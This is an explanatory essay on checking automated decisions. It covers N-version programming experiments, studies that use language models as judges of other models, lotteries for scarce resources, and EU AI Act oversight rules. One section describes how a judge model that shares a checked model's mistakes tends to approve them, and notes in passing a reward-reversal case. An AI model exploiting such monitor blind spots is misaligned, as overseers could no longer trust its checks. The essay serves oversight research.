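A second program can check every decision for much less than a human reviewer would cost. Engineers tried this long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting system uses the answer most programs give. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three cases in a million.

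In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on another million tests and compared their output with that of a program they had already tested extensively.

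Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once.

According to the published counts, a single program failed on an average of about 700 tests per million. In a randomly chosen group of three, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests per million. Voting would therefore have removed about 95% of failures, but left more than thirty times as many as if the programs had failed independently, when the figure would have been about one per million.

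About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The joint failures that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so these errors did not come from a shared classroom. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the shared mistakes.

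The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson claimed that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it never works.

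Testing cannot always show how often two programs will fail together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. If two programs failed together once in a billion hours on average, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

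Separate programs give the least protection against a wrong objective. All the students worked from one specification, so if it had reversed the rule for launching, 27 programs that followed it perfectly would have given the same wrong answer. Comparing two programs can still help detect other faults. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when the outputs of its two programs differed.

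Cost was long the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with the method again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may be even more alike than the students' programs were.

### Language models that check one another

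Developers also use language models to judge the work of other models, which raises the same question about independence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

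The researchers then asked nine models to mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions with a known key, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Part of the overall pattern arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the association between similarity and higher marks remained for all nine judges after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

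A company therefore cannot make a judge impartial just by choosing a different model. If the judge shares the mistakes of the model it checks, it will tend to approve them. A checking program can raise n in the sampling formula to include every case the system decides, but this does not help if d is close to zero for the faults the program shares with the system.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of it. This is a concern for oversight because people find it harder to spot a capable model's mistakes and may rely more on other models to find them.

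The models date from about 2024, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, so the results do not show how well current models check long documents or decisions about benefits. The researchers also note that they found correlations and did not prove that similarity causes the generous marks. Testing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

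Even a judge with many of the same blind spots could catch a gross error if it received the aim separately. A second model instructed to look for cheerful stories would probably have rejected the explicit text of 2019, while one that used the reversed reward would have given it the highest score.

### Deciding some cases by lot

If supervisors cannot find every fault, an office can also make its decisions less uniform, so that an undiscovered fault does not exclude the same people every time. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for doing this when there are not enough jobs, treatments or benefits for everyone who deserves them.

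Jain and colleagues base their argument on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. If the hospital always chooses the first, the second has no chance of getting the kidney, despite having almost as strong a claim. Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance but still gives those with weaker claims some chance. Jain and colleagues add that an algorithm can only estimate the strength of a claim, so always picking the highest score treats an uncertain ranking as if it were exact.

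In the scholarship example, the office could draw the two winners by lottery, one after the other, with each applicant's chance proportional to their score. If the scores are right, the strongest applicant, A, gets a place 61% of the time instead of always. If someone has reversed the scale, A gets a place 15% of the time instead of never. The lottery makes the selection much worse when the scores are right, and it offers limited protection against a reversed scale because the reversal also gives the strongest applicants the lowest chances.

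The philosopher Brad Hooker raises a similar objection. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and another 1%, it would seem very unfair to give the second a kidney because they won a lottery. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. An office that can help a quarter of applicants might give half its places to the highest scorers and fill the rest by lottery from applicants just above and below the usual cut-off.

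One test of the partial lottery used Swiss data on unemployed people and a model that predicted who would still be out of work after a year. The lottery made the selection 0.8% less accurate. The loss was small partly because the ranking was already uncertain. Only about 63% of the people ranked in the top quarter remained unemployed for a year, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, when the lottery lowered expected accuracy by 2%, over 20% fewer people were rejected by every decision-maker.

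Another version uses the lottery only for people on whom similar models disagree. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the same data. People whom all 11 models placed in the top quarter received help, and everyone else's chance of receiving it was proportional to the number of models that placed them there. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of places and reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This method would not protect anyone from a reversed label in the original data, because all 11 models would learn the same reversal and agree.

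Lotteries can also produce evidence of a fault. An office normally learns how the people it selects turn out, but not how the people it rejects would have done. Suppose it awards 50 of its 1,000 scholarships by a lottery among all applicants and the rest by score. The lottery must ignore the scores for this comparison to work. If 80% of the 50 lottery winners pass their first year but only 50% of the other 950 students do, the office has strong evidence that its scores are making its choices worse.

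Jain and colleagues do not recommend randomness for every decision. They argue that a criminal court has to decide each case on its own facts, and that defendants are not competing for a limited number of acquittals. The same reasoning applies to a debt notice, because a person either owes the money or does not. They also do not think the natural inconsistency of human decisions is a good substitute for randomness, because prejudice can concentrate people's errors on the same groups. A lottery may also make an unfair refusal harder to challenge unless the office records who lost the draw and who had a low score.

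### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The systems must allow overrides and have a stop button or something similar, but the Act leaves the choice of oversight method largely open.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under Article 26. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The guide lists two common weaknesses in the power to override: staff have to ask someone more senior, or nobody records what they did.

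Article 14 does not specify a sample size, a test of direction or a number of appeals that should trigger an investigation. Its most specific rule is that two people must confirm each biometric match, but it waives this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Machinery is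 now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but the law will presume that a developer who follows them meets the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for finishing them, and in April 2026 the European Commission still described the work as ongoing.
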